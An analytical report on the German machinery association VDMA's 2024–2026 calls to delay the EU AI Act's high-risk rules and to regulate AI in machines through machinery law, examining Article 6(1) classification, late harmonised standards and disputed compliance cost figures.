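# VDMA's calls to simplify and delay the EU AI Act, 2024–2025

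## How the AI Act's high-risk rules reach machinery

VDMA is a business association of German and European machinery makers with about 3,600 member companies. After the European Union adopted the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on AI, in 2024, VDMA asked the EU to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk AI, which companies may sell only if it meets detailed requirements. It also asked the EU to govern the AI in machines through machinery law instead of applying those rules directly. Both requests concern the overlap between the AI Act and older EU product law.

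More than 80% of VDMA's members are small or medium-sized firms, according to its position paper on EU product law, *A Trusted System, Finely Tuned* (2025). The members come from Germany, Austria, Italy, Poland and the Benelux states. The machinery industry exports roughly 80% of its products beyond Europe.

In *AI Act*, its entry of 27 June 2024 in the German parliament's lobby register, VDMA supported common EU rules on AI because separate national rules would split the single market. It accepted that basic rules would help to protect fundamental rights and win acceptance for the technology, but warned that the Act could unsettle smaller companies and slow the spread of AI, especially in applications with little potential to scale. A firm that sells forty units of a special-purpose machine, for example, has only forty sales over which to spread the cost of compliance. By 2026, VDMA's deputy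 executive director, Hartmut Rauen, was saying that the Act was already causing uncertainty and delaying industrial AI, in a statement carried by PlasticPortal's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*.

### Safety goals, standards and self-assessment

Much of EU product law follows a common model, the New Legislative Framework (NLF), in which lawmakers set safety goals and European standards bodies work out the technical detail. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or the Machinery Regulation, follows this model and replaces a 2006 directive. It requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic not lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation leaves the design of a stop circuit that meets this requirement to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose references the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal.

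When a manufacturer builds a machine to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer who does not use one must work out from the text of the law what is enough to comply, and then defend that judgement.

Before a machine goes on sale, the manufacturer must also carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the law. The NLF offers eight main procedures for this, called Modules A to H. Under Module A, the manufacturer checks its own product. The others involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products.

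VDMA considers Module A one of the foundations of the NLF and wants it available wherever the risk allows. It argues that notified bodies draw on the same scarce engineers as manufacturers and market inspectors. It adds that AI has few notified bodies and no settled standards, so two bodies could assess the same product differently. VDMA also credits Module A with steady gains in machine safety, but the paper gives no accident figures to support this.

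### The two conditions in Article 6(1)

The AI Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI largely alone and puts its heaviest duties on the high-risk group. An AI system can enter that group through a list of sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. AI in machines mostly enters through Article 6(1), which covers products that already have their own EU safety law. The text, on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, contains two conditions, and a system is high-risk only if it meets both:

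- The AI is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under its own law.

Annex I of the AI Act lists the 2006 Machinery Directive. When the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive, references to the directive are read as references to the regulation.

Companies long had to interpret these conditions without official guidance. The Commission was required to issue guidelines by 2 February 2026 but published a draft on 19 May, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) create no new duties but are the fullest official interpretation of Article 6(1).

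The safety-component condition is harder than it looks, because the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation define the term differently. VDMA's policy officer for technical regulation, Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, set the two definitions side by side in slides for a machine-safety event. They part on four points:

| | AI Act, Article 3(14) | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(3) |
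|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the part | A safety function, or any purpose at all if failure would cause danger | Always a safety function |
| What a failure endangers | People or property | People |
| Route to the market | Inside the machine or separately | Separately only |
| Role in the machine | Any | The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place |

The Commission holds that only the AI Act's definition of a safety component counts for Article 6(1), and it is much the wider of the two definitions. The manufacturer's stated purpose determines whether a part has a safety function, but a part with a purely commercial purpose is still a safety component if its failure would put someone at risk. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency. The system is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide.

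The condition on third-party assessment further limits which machines are covered. Article 25 of the Machinery Regulation sorts machines by two lists in that regulation's Annex I, which is separate from the AI Act's Annex I. A notified body must take part in the assessment of machines in the six Part A categories. For the nineteen categories in Part B, which include metal presses, chainsaws and devices that detect people, the manufacturer may use Module A only if it builds to harmonised standards, or to substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover all the relevant requirements. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which discusses the regulation with the Commission, recorded the same rule in its draft minutes of April 2026. Machines on neither list go through Module A.

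Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning. One covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The other covers machines whose makers have built in such systems, and the notified body assesses only the learning system.

The Commission's draft goes further and treats Part B products as also meeting the condition, even when the manufacturer applies harmonised standards and does not use a notified body. The Commission reasons that compulsory standards are themselves a form of extra scrutiny, and that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not determine how risky its product is. Lawmakers wrote that principle into a recital of the EU's toy safety law, and the Commission extends it to machinery by analogy. However, Article 6(1) refers to a product "required to undergo"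 third-party assessment, and a press maker that follows the standards in full does not have to undergo one. If the Commission's reading holds, the AI in that press would still be high-risk even though the maker could use the standards to avoid an outside examination.

On the Commission's reading, the wide definition of a safety component can make an AI high-risk even if it has no safety function. Suppose a hand-fed metal press contains an AI that adjusts the stroke to save energy, and an error could close the press at the wrong moment. On that reading, the AI is high-risk because its failure endangers the operator and the press is on the Part B list. The same software would not be high-risk in a machine on neither list.

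### A robot cell

An industrial robot that works without a fence might use two AI models. One is a neural network trained to recognise people in camera images of the surrounding floor, and it slows or stops the arm when someone comes near. The other uses motor current and vibration data to forecast when a gearbox will need replacing.

The vision system clearly meets the safety-component condition. The Commission illustrates a safety function with a nearly identical system, one that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. If the network keeps learning in the factory, it also falls under Part A of the machinery list, so a notified body must assess it and it is high-risk.

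The maintenance model is not high-risk as long as its job is to avoid unplanned stoppages and a wrong forecast costs only money. But the Commission counts detecting wear as a safety function when the worn part's failure could hurt someone. The same model therefore has a safety function if the manufacturer uses it to monitor the brakes that hold the arm up in a power cut and offers it as protection for workers. If it also keeps learning, it would be high-risk, like the vision system.

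It is much less certain whether "self-evolving" covers a network that learned before sale and has not changed since. The testing company Intertek (2025) puts the vast majority of machine-learning systems in use in this class. The Machinery Regulation does not define the term. Its recital 55, which Gorenflos López reproduces, contrasts systems that evolve by machine learning with software that can neither learn nor evolve and only executes certain programmed functions. A frozen network fits neither description well, because it can no longer learn but nobody programmed its behaviour line by line. Gorenflos López told the audience that many gradations between the two extremes are conceivable, and that the official guide to the regulation might settle the matter.

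Intertek argues that frozen models count as self-evolving, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from training and remains after training stops. This is a reasonable point about safety but a weaker reading of the text, because if every trained model is self-evolving, the word adds nothing to "machine learning". The regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour over its life, which suggests change after sale. Intertek sells testing and certification and would gain from the broad reading. The Commission's guide has not resolved the question. IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, reports in its update *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that four chapters had come out by November 2026, but the editors had not yet agreed on the one about AI safety functions.

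If frozen models do not count as self-evolving, whether the same AI is high-risk appears to depend on whether it is sold separately or built into a machine, even though the danger to the worker is the same. When a supplier sells the camera and its frozen network as a separate protective device, the AI is high-risk on the Commission's reading, because devices that detect people are a Part B category. When a robot maker builds the identical network into its own machine, the AI appears not to be high-risk, because Part B has no category for built-in systems and does not list industrial robots.

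### What follows from the high-risk label

The Machinery Regulation already sets special requirements for safety systems that learn. Such a system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It must allow data on its safety-related decisions to be recorded and kept available for one year. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The regulation also bars changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes the machine makes while learning.

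The AI Act puts a second set of duties on the provider, who in this industry is usually the machine's manufacturer:

- a risk management system (Article 9)
- control over the quality of training and test data (Article 10)
- technical documentation (Article 11)
- automatic logging (Article 12)
- clear information for the companies that use the system (Article 13)
- human oversight (Article 14)
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15)
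- a quality management system for the company itself (Article 17)

For the robot cell, Article 10 would require showing that the training images represent the people, clothing and lighting the camera will record. The factory that runs the robot must also assign competent staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with lower ceilings for small firms, according to IBF Solutions.

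Whether these duties apply directly to a manufacturer depends on which section of Annex I of the AI Act lists the law covering its product. Section A lists laws that follow the EU's New Legislative Framework (NLF), such as those on toys, lifts and medical devices, and it originally included machinery law. The high-risk requirements apply directly to Section A products, in addition to the product's own law. The Act lets manufacturers include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality systems, and the Commission maintains that this avoids duplicate work.

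Section B lists laws with their own approval systems, such as those on cars, aircraft and farm tractors. AI in these products can still count as high-risk under Article 6(1), but almost none of the Act's other provisions apply to it. Instead, the EU has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product's own law. VDMA wanted machinery moved from Section A to Section B so that robot makers, like car makers, would only have to follow their product's own law and not the AI Act as well.

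Gorenflos López's slides also give the timetable as it stood in September 2025. Most of the AI Act would apply from 2 August 2026, but Article 6(1) only from 2 August 2027. The Machinery Regulation would apply from 20 January 2027, bringing compulsory outside assessment for safety systems that learn. The maker of the robot cell would have had to satisfy the new machinery law in January and the AI Act little more than six months later, and the standards for the AI Act were already running late. The EU did not push back the AI Act's high-risk dates until the summer of 2026, through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

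## The call for postponement while harmonised standards are missing

VDMA argued that manufacturers could not reasonably apply the high-risk rules before the relevant harmonised standards existed. Like other laws based on the New Legislative Framework (NLF), the AI Act relies on such standards for technical detail, and none were available throughout 2025.

### What a manufacturer lacks without standards

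Article 15 requires the neural network in the robot cell's camera to be accurate and robust, but gives no figure for how often it may fail to recognise a person. A harmonised standard could set out a test, the lighting and clothing to include, and the highest acceptable error rate. A manufacturer whose network passed would have a presumption of conformity. Without a standard, the manufacturer has to devise the test, decide what error rate is low enough and defend both choices if a market inspector disagrees. If a standard then appears with a different test, the manufacturer may have to collect new images and retrain the network.

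The German digital industry association Bitkom also wrote, in *Status and challenges in the standardization of high-risk requirements* (2024), that late standards prolong legal uncertainty and raise compliance costs for AI companies in general.

For some machines, the missing standards also close off a legal route. The maker of a metal press, or of another machine in Part B of the Machinery Regulation's list, may assess its own product if it builds to harmonised standards. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds a condition when the machine contains high-risk AI. The maker keeps that option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. While neither exists, the press maker cannot meet the condition, however closely it follows the standards for presses, and has to go to a notified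 body. (The clause would have little purpose if such machines never contained high-risk AI, which supports the Commission's reading of Part B.)

This is the best reason for a delay, because here the missing standards affect which procedure the manufacturer may use as well as how much it pays. But the EU could have solved the problem without a delay. In a position paper of April 2026, VDMA proposed rewording Article 43(3) so that a high-risk AI component would not by itself require outside assessment.

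### A timetable that kept slipping

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and in June 2025 the Commission extended it to August. They also missed the extended deadline, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

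CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the standards. The Commission's request covers conformity assessment and nine subjects that correspond to the Act's duties for providers of high-risk AI, from risk management to quality management.

In his slides of 23 September 2025, Gorenflos López compared the committee's plan with the legal deadlines. He put the latest date for finished standards at 2 February 2026, six months before most of the Act was due to apply. JTC 21 planned to finish most of them between 9 July and 12 December 2026. He expected most to take at least 12 months longer than that. Machine makers had a later deadline than other companies, because Article 6(1) was not due to apply until 2 August 2027:

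| | Date | Distance from 2 August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Latest date for finished standards | 2 February 2026 | 18 months before |
| Start of JTC 21's planned window | 9 July 2026 | Almost 13 months before |
| End of the planned window | 12 December 2026 | Less than 8 months before |
| Start of the window after a 12-month slip | 9 July 2027 | 24 days before |
| End of the window after a 12-month slip | 12 December 2027 | More than 4 months after |

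The case for delaying the rules for machinery therefore depended heavily on his forecast. If JTC 21 had kept to its plan, machine makers would have had at least seven months with most of the standards, more than his six-month minimum. With a 12-month slip, the earliest standards would have arrived three weeks before the deadline and the latest well after it.

He had grounds for pessimism. JTC 21 allowed 52 weeks to take a standard from first working draft to publication:

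- 4 weeks to circulate the draft
- 10 weeks to settle the first comments
- 12 weeks for a public enquiry
- 10 weeks to settle the comments from the enquiry
- 8 weeks for the formal vote
- 8 weeks of administration in between and at the end

The schedule already relied on the standards bodies translating the text afterwards, speeding up the paperwork and skipping the usual assessment of whether a draft is fit to become a harmonised standard. According to his slides, one stage of the normal process is hard to predict and can take up to 34 weeks. With so few steps left to cut, the schedule could not accommodate a long dispute over a draft.

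So far he has been proved right. On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first standard, EN 18286, in the Official Journal, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). When Marcelin updated the briefing two days later, JTC 21 was still working on the other standards and had less than two months left in its planned window.

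EN 18286 is of little help to the robot maker or the press maker because it covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work, and not how reliably a camera must detect people. The AI Act's quality management duty, in Article 17, is also not among the technical requirements that Article 43(3) refers to, so a press maker that applied EN 18286 in full would still need a notified body.

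The standards had problems besides lateness. Bitkom's *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025) criticises many drafts as too detailed and too specifically European, which made them hard to combine with international standards and to use across industries. This matters to manufacturers that sell the same machine inside and outside Europe. A longer deadline would not solve this problem, but it would give the committee time to revise the drafts.

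In *Securing Europe's Competitive Edge on the International Market* (2025), VDMA also backed a revision of the EU's standardisation regulation to keep the standards system efficient, inclusive and in line with international work. Separately, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent.

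### How long a delay?

VDMA was less specific than its allies about the length of a delay. It sent members of the German parliament a six-page paper on the AI Act on 13 March 2025, according to the Bundestag's lobby register. It said that the European Commission's *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), published that April, rightly stressed the opportunities of industrial AI and that "small-scale regulations must not stand in the way of this". In October it welcomed the priorities of the Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) because they directed AI towards uses that bring real benefits to the economy. The summaries of both reactions on VDMA's *Artificial Intelligence* page do not mention postponement. When the Commission consulted on simplifying digital law, VDMA called for bold simplification, according to its *Digitalisation strategy* page.

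"Stop the clock" is the Brussels phrase for moving a law's dates without changing its content. On the AI Act, it was BDI's slogan more than VDMA's. VDMA used it in May 2025 about the EU's deforestation rules, in its *Stellungnahme zu den EU-Vorschriften zur Minimierung der Entwaldung und Waldschädigung* (2025). VDMA's members, especially the medium-sized ones, could hardly trace materials back to the plot of land they came from.

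The Federation of German Industries (BDI) asked for a "stop-the-clock" on the AI Act in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook* (15 July 2025). It wanted an extension of at least 24 months, and ideally 36 months from the day the standards appeared. ZVEI, the electrical and digital industry association, considered 24 months from the availability of harmonised standards realistic in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung* (2025). Bitkom made longer implementation periods its first recommendation.

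These requests lead to different dates. A fixed extension of 24 months would have delayed Article 6(1) to August 2029. If the standards arrived between July and December 2027, as Gorenflos López's forecast implied, ZVEI's formula would have delayed it to the second half of 2029 and BDI's preferred formula to the second half of 2030. Any further delay to the standards would have pushed back the ZVEI and BDI dates, but not the fixed date.

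Tying the deadline to the standards protects manufacturers from having to comply before the standards are available. But it also leaves the date when the law will apply unknown, which conflicts with associations' complaints about uncertainty. A manufacturer that invested early in testing and documentation could have to compete for years with others that had not. The EU eventually chose fixed dates, including August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I of the AI Act.

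### The request to delay the Machinery Regulation

In September 2025 four European industry associations asked the Commission to postpone parts of the Machinery Regulation as well. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* lists them as CECE (construction equipment), CECIMO (machine tools), EGMF (garden equipment) and FEM (materials handling). VDMA is not on the list.

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), the four associations asked that compulsory outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems start at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the regulation had settled which systems must be assessed. They also asked to move two other requirements from 20 January to 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, takes effect. One requirement concerns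 protection against corruption of a machine's controls through connected devices, and the other concerns the reliability of control systems that learn.

On AI, the associations argued that safety functions are part of a machine's basic architecture, so a manufacturer has to know early in the design whether its software will need outside assessment. They expected distorted competition and uneven levels of safety across the EU if manufacturers, authorities and notified bodies interpreted "self-evolving" differently.

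Postponing the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act would have affected safety more than postponing the AI Act alone. It would have delayed, for an unknown period, the requirement that a notified body examine self-learning safety systems from January 2027. The guide's chapter on AI safety functions was still unfinished in November 2026, so under the associations' formula the examinations could not have begun before late 2028.

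The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which represents 45 million workers and sits on the Machinery Expert Group, opposed the request in November 2025. It argued mainly that notified bodies can be accredited to assess AI without harmonised standards. In that case, accreditors review whether a body's procedures match the state of the art and whether its staff are competent. The body also demonstrates its methods on test models and gathers information from manufacturers.

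ETUC also objected to tying a legal deadline to an unfinished guide. It argued that the guide can only clarify what the regulation already contains, and that nobody could tell when the editors would finish. The slow progress since then has strengthened this objection. Industry also helps prepare the guide, so the associations were asking for a time limit that would start only when their own side's work was complete.

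ETUC said that companies had known for years that the cybersecurity requirements were coming, and that those that had not prepared would not do so with more time. It also expected that, two years after a postponement, buyers would find it almost impossible to tell which machines met the higher requirements and which had gone on sale under the old ones.

ETUC was less convincing when it called the Machinery Regulation's list of machines clear enough already, as the dispute over whether a frozen neural network counts as self-evolving shows. But this uncertainty comes from the regulation's wording, so technical standards on accuracy or logging would not remove it. The Commission could resolve it by finishing one chapter of its guide.

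The associations dropped the AI request in early 2026 and kept the one on cybersecurity. They gave no reason, but IBF Solutions suggests they may have wanted to improve their chances.

### Unworkable, or only more expensive?

The argument for delay is weaker if manufacturers can comply without harmonised standards, even at higher cost and with less certainty. The law mostly suggests that this is their situation. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so a manufacturer may show by other means that it meets the Act, and a notified body may judge the evidence against the text of the law.

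In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two ETUC officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), write that standards explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot replace it. If so, the requirement can apply before the standard is ready. But they also accept that manufacturers need to know which requirements will apply and how compliance will be assessed. They were writing about the 2026 reform, but industry had made much the same complaint about the missing standards.

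The press maker's position is harder. Without AI standards or common specifications, it loses the right to assess its own machine and can comply only if a notified body has the time and expertise to examine it. If too few bodies can do this work, some firms will be unable to comply in practice, even though the law gives them a way to do so. VDMA's position paper on product law cites the scarcity of notified bodies as a reason to protect self-assessment. ETUC's reply explains how a body can qualify, but not how many had done so, how long an examination would take or what it would cost. Those figures would help settle the dispute more than further argument about the role of standards.

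The most detailed cost figures come from the revised industry paper, *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), and they concern cybersecurity, not AI. The associations' members put the cost of compliance at more than €1 million for each platform architecture, the common technical base of a range of machines. The items add up to about €1.33 million:

- €20,000 to identify the relevant standards
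- €30,000 for training
- €20,000 for a gap analysis
- €60,000 for a risk analysis
- €1.2 million for six full-time staff who revise the design over two years

That would come to roughly €33,000 a machine for a company that sells forty machines on one platform. Such a sum could make a product unprofitable even if the company could still comply. The estimates come from companies that wanted a delay. They cover the full cost of compliance, so they do not show how much a harmonised standard would save. Some manufacturers expected to pay another €5 million because of duplicated requirements, but the associations described 70% of those costs as "generic and unavoidable".

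*European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, such as the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. It calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of "efficient" compliance with the AI Act, which fits the view that standards make compliance cheaper and easier. These companies may, however, find it easier to demonstrate conformity without such standards than a small machine maker would.

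A delay also carries safety risks for the people who work with the machines. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The truck has kept no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. They give no accident figures, but the AI Act's rules on data quality and logging address this kind of failure. With each year of postponement, factories and warehouses add more machines that never had to meet those rules.

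## The call to take machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules

A postponement would have given machine makers more time, but they would still have had to apply two laws to the same machine. VDMA's second demand concerned this overlap, arguing that EU law already strictly regulates the safety of machines, with or without AI, and that the AI Act adds a second layer. In the statement carried by PlasticPortal.eu, Rauen called this "burdensome double regulation". In its April 2026 position paper, VDMA told lawmakers to look to the Machinery Regulation for "proper essential health and safety requirements".

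ZVEI's *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025) argues that industry has used AI methods for decades and that both product law and the EU's new product liability directive already cover them. ZVEI says this distinguishes industrial AI from AI in fields that previously had no rules. The argument fits machinery law, which requires the same result whether a relay or a neural network controls the machine.

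### From clashing definitions to a demand on scope

In June 2025, ZVEI (2025) asked the EU to exempt all products under Section A of the AI Act's Annex I from the Act. VDMA's 2025 papers on the New Legislative Framework (NLF) do not go that far. In the August version, VDMA mentioned AI only as a field with too few notified bodies and no supporting standards, and took its example of incoherent lawmaking from a different EU proposal.

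In November, VDMA's *Ein vertrauenswürdiges, fein abgestimmtes System* (2025) instead used the two conflicting definitions of a safety component as its example. VDMA proposed that lawmakers use a recital to justify every departure from the standard NLF wording. It also wanted the Commission to analyse overlaps with existing law whenever it assesses the impact of a new law. These proposals might have made later laws more consistent, but they would have left machinery in Section A.

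In the April 2026 paper, VDMA explicitly called for "at least" the Machinery Regulation to move from Section A to Section B. It wrote that it stood firmly by this position, so it had presumably adopted the position earlier, but the NLF papers do not show when.

The words "at least" matter because other associations wanted to move every Section A law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), dated 12 March, made that request on behalf of 48 associations. ZVEI, BDI and Orgalim, the European technology industries' association, signed it, but VDMA did not. BDI repeated the request in its *Digital Fitness Check*. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews, also favoured a more sector-specific approach, provided robust safeguards remained.

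### A different route for the same requirements?

For Section B products, the AI requirements apply through the product's own law. If machinery moved to Section B, the maker of the robot cell would be exempt from the duties in Articles 9 to 15 only until the EU wrote equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation.

Industry groups gave different accounts of how many AI requirements would eventually apply. In June 2025 ZVEI wanted AI-specific requirements only where necessary. DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, likewise wanted the EU to look for gaps in product law and adjust it "if necessary". Four weeks later, DIGITALEUROPE made a much larger commitment in *Responding to criticisms of the Annex I merger* (2026), promising that "all high-risk obligations remain".

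The European Parliament's proposal of March 2026, which would have merged the two sections, did not guarantee that the sectoral rules would include AI requirements. DIGITALEUROPE pointed to a clause under which the new sectoral rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act, which sets an upper limit on the requirements but no minimum. It also described the proposal as empowering the Commission to add AI requirements, which would not oblige the Commission to do so. One of the main objections in TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) was that nothing in the Parliament's text obliged the EU to regulate AI in these products.

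### What both laws require

How far the AI Act repeats machinery law varies from duty to duty:

| | Both laws | Only the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify dangers to health and safety, including from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them | Cover risks to fundamental rights; test the AI against measures and thresholds set in advance; keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life |
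| Documentation | Keep a technical file that shows how the product meets the law | Record where the training data came from and how the provider selected and labelled it; describe the human oversight measures |
| Conformity assessment | Check the product before sale and declare that it conforms | Include the AI requirements in the check; use a notified body only if it also meets the AI Act's criteria |

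Both laws require the maker of the robot cell to consider what happens if the camera misses a person, but only the AI Act requires the maker to record how it chose the images that trained the network.

Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act as written, a robot maker follows the machinery conformity assessment procedure, and the AI requirements become part of it. The Act also provides for a single technical file. DIGITALEUROPE therefore overstated the duplication when it wrote that the maker must run two separate conformity assessments that "cannot be merged into one", though it describes Article 43(3) correctly later in the same document.

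DIGITALEUROPE's better argument is that combining the procedures still leaves overlapping requirements. For example, both laws require logging for safety systems that learn. The maker can design one log for both laws but has to check it against two sets of rules. The original AI Act had no provision that let the maker skip a requirement when machinery law already achieved the same result.

Both laws may require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they define the term differently. Under machinery law, an unplanned change qualifies if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The AI Act's definition also covers unplanned changes that affect compliance with its own requirements. If a manufacturer retrains the camera's network on new images, the change could therefore be a substantial modification under one law but not the other. VDMA wanted the machinery definition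 to apply throughout the NLF.

Notified bodies are another practical obstacle, because a body that examines machines may assess their AI only after an authority has checked that the body meets the AI Act's criteria. DIGITALEUROPE reported that only about 20 of 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act. It gave no figure for machinery, where the need for notified bodies is smaller because manufacturers assess most machines themselves.

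EU lawmakers left the dispute about duplication open even in the regulation that amended the AI Act. In one recital, they describe the Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it, but in another they accept that applying the Act and the Machinery Regulation together "might lead to overlaps".

### The cost figures

The best-known cost estimates come from VDMA's allies. According to DIGITALEUROPE's joint statement of March 2026, developing a high-risk AI system costs a small or medium-sized firm up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The statement attributes these figures to the Commission.

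Bonefeld-Dahl traces the first figure to a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, later explained its largest item, a new quality management system, which it estimated would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain (CEPS 2021). Only a company with no such system would pay the full amount. The €319,000 figure lies within that range, so most of it is probably the cost of building a quality system from nothing.

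The evidence for the top of the range was thin. An EU official told Tech Monitor that an estimate of up to €400,000 came from a single expert. It was based on the medical device sector and applied to companies with 100 employees that had to build a quality system from scratch. Commission staff said they had left quality systems out of the official impact assessment because most companies making AI already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

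ZVEI's *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Commission's estimate falls to between €23,850 and €40,400 when a company can reuse its existing systems. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher. For a company that sells forty machines, the lower estimate is roughly €600 to €1,000 a machine, and €319,000 is about €8,000 a machine.

A machine maker's likely costs depend largely on the quality system it already has. Manufacturers interviewed by Kilian and colleagues expected the AI standards to align closely with ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, but also expected to change their processes extensively. Machinery law does not require manufacturers that assess their own products to have a certified quality system. A small specialist without one could therefore face costs near the top of the estimated range, while a larger firm with a mature system probably would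 not.

The figure of €600,000 has a weaker basis. DIGITALEUROPE's joint statement attributed it to Kilian and colleagues, and Bonefeld-Dahl lists the parts:

- €300,000 in annual operating costs
- more than €200,000 for certification
- €100,000 for personnel

In the study, these amounts come from different companies. Legal technology firms reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000, and one medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000. The €100,000 was the yearly cost of compliance staff, which Kilian and colleagues called a significant burden for a start-up with fewer than 20 employees. The sum of these amounts doesn't describe any company they interviewed, and it may count staff twice, because the legal technology firms' totals could already include them. Kilian and colleagues summarised compliance costs as €100,000 to €300,000 a year. Their sample included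 machinery companies, but none of the three amounts came from one.

By April, DIGITALEUROPE was citing almost the same sum as the initial cost for a company of 50 employees that adds an AI safety component, and said the figure was based on "Commission methodology". The March statement had attributed only the €319,000 to the Commission.

DIGITALEUROPE also put the cost of the "dual-track system" at €31 billion over five years. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published in 2021 by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave the same total for the cost of the whole AI Act, as first proposed, to the entire EU economy. If DIGITALEUROPE's figure comes from that paper, it does not measure overlap with product law. Bonefeld-Dahl's article, which has €31 billion in its title, also gives DIGITALEUROPE's own estimate of €3.3 billion a year for complying with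 the AI Act, which comes to about half of the €31 billion over five years.

All these figures measure the cost of complying with the AI Act, including duties that machinery law does not contain. None separates out the cost of doing the same work twice. Manufacturers would save the full amounts only if the requirements were dropped. If every obligation still applied after a move to Section B, as DIGITALEUROPE promised, they would save only the cost of the duplicated work.

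### The warning of a structural gap

On 7 April 2026, 32 organisations published an open letter against merging the two sections. The signatories included the consumer organisation BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi and European associations of doctors and hospitals. According to DIGITALEUROPE's reply two days later, the signatories warned of a "structural gap" in the protection of consumers, patients and fundamental rights.

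Much of that concern applies more to toys and medical devices than to factory equipment. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) raised the issue closest to VDMA's industry when it wrote to Germany's labour minister on 23 March that the merger would remove the AI Act's protection for people who work alongside machines.

The critics relied heavily on research by TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German testing companies. The lab examined twelve product laws in Section A and found requirements specific to AI in only one, the Machinery Regulation. This is evidence against moving all of Section A, but little evidence against VDMA's narrower request for machinery. The method is also limited because a law that never mentions AI may still cover a dangerous AI system through its general safety requirements.

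TÜV AI.Lab argued that general requirements are not enough because AI fails in ways that conventional software usually does not. Its behaviour depends on the training data, a small change in the input can produce a large error, and performance can drift during use. These are sound technical points, although testing companies would also gain from rules requiring more outside assessment. DIGITALEUROPE accused the certification industry of defending "a stream of mandatory third-party assessments".

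DIGITALEUROPE replied that the finding described existing law, not the result of the merger, since the EU would add AI requirements to the sectoral laws afterwards. TÜV AI.Lab expected these amendments to be complete in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest and to apply from the early to mid-2030s, which would leave a gap of five to ten years. DIGITALEUROPE answered that any extra delay would be "negligible" because the Commission could use delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that is much quicker than amending each law in full.

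DIGITALEUROPE was probably right about the legal texts but too optimistic about the standards. Its plan relied on new standards for each sector. VDMA's NLF paper cites 2024 EU averages of 1.7 years to adopt a request for standards, 3.2 years to deliver them and 1.2 years to publish them, or about six years in all. Adapting general AI standards might be faster, but a new route could still leave machine makers with new requirements and no matching standards, the same problem that led to the call for postponement.

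### Does machinery law cover the same risks?

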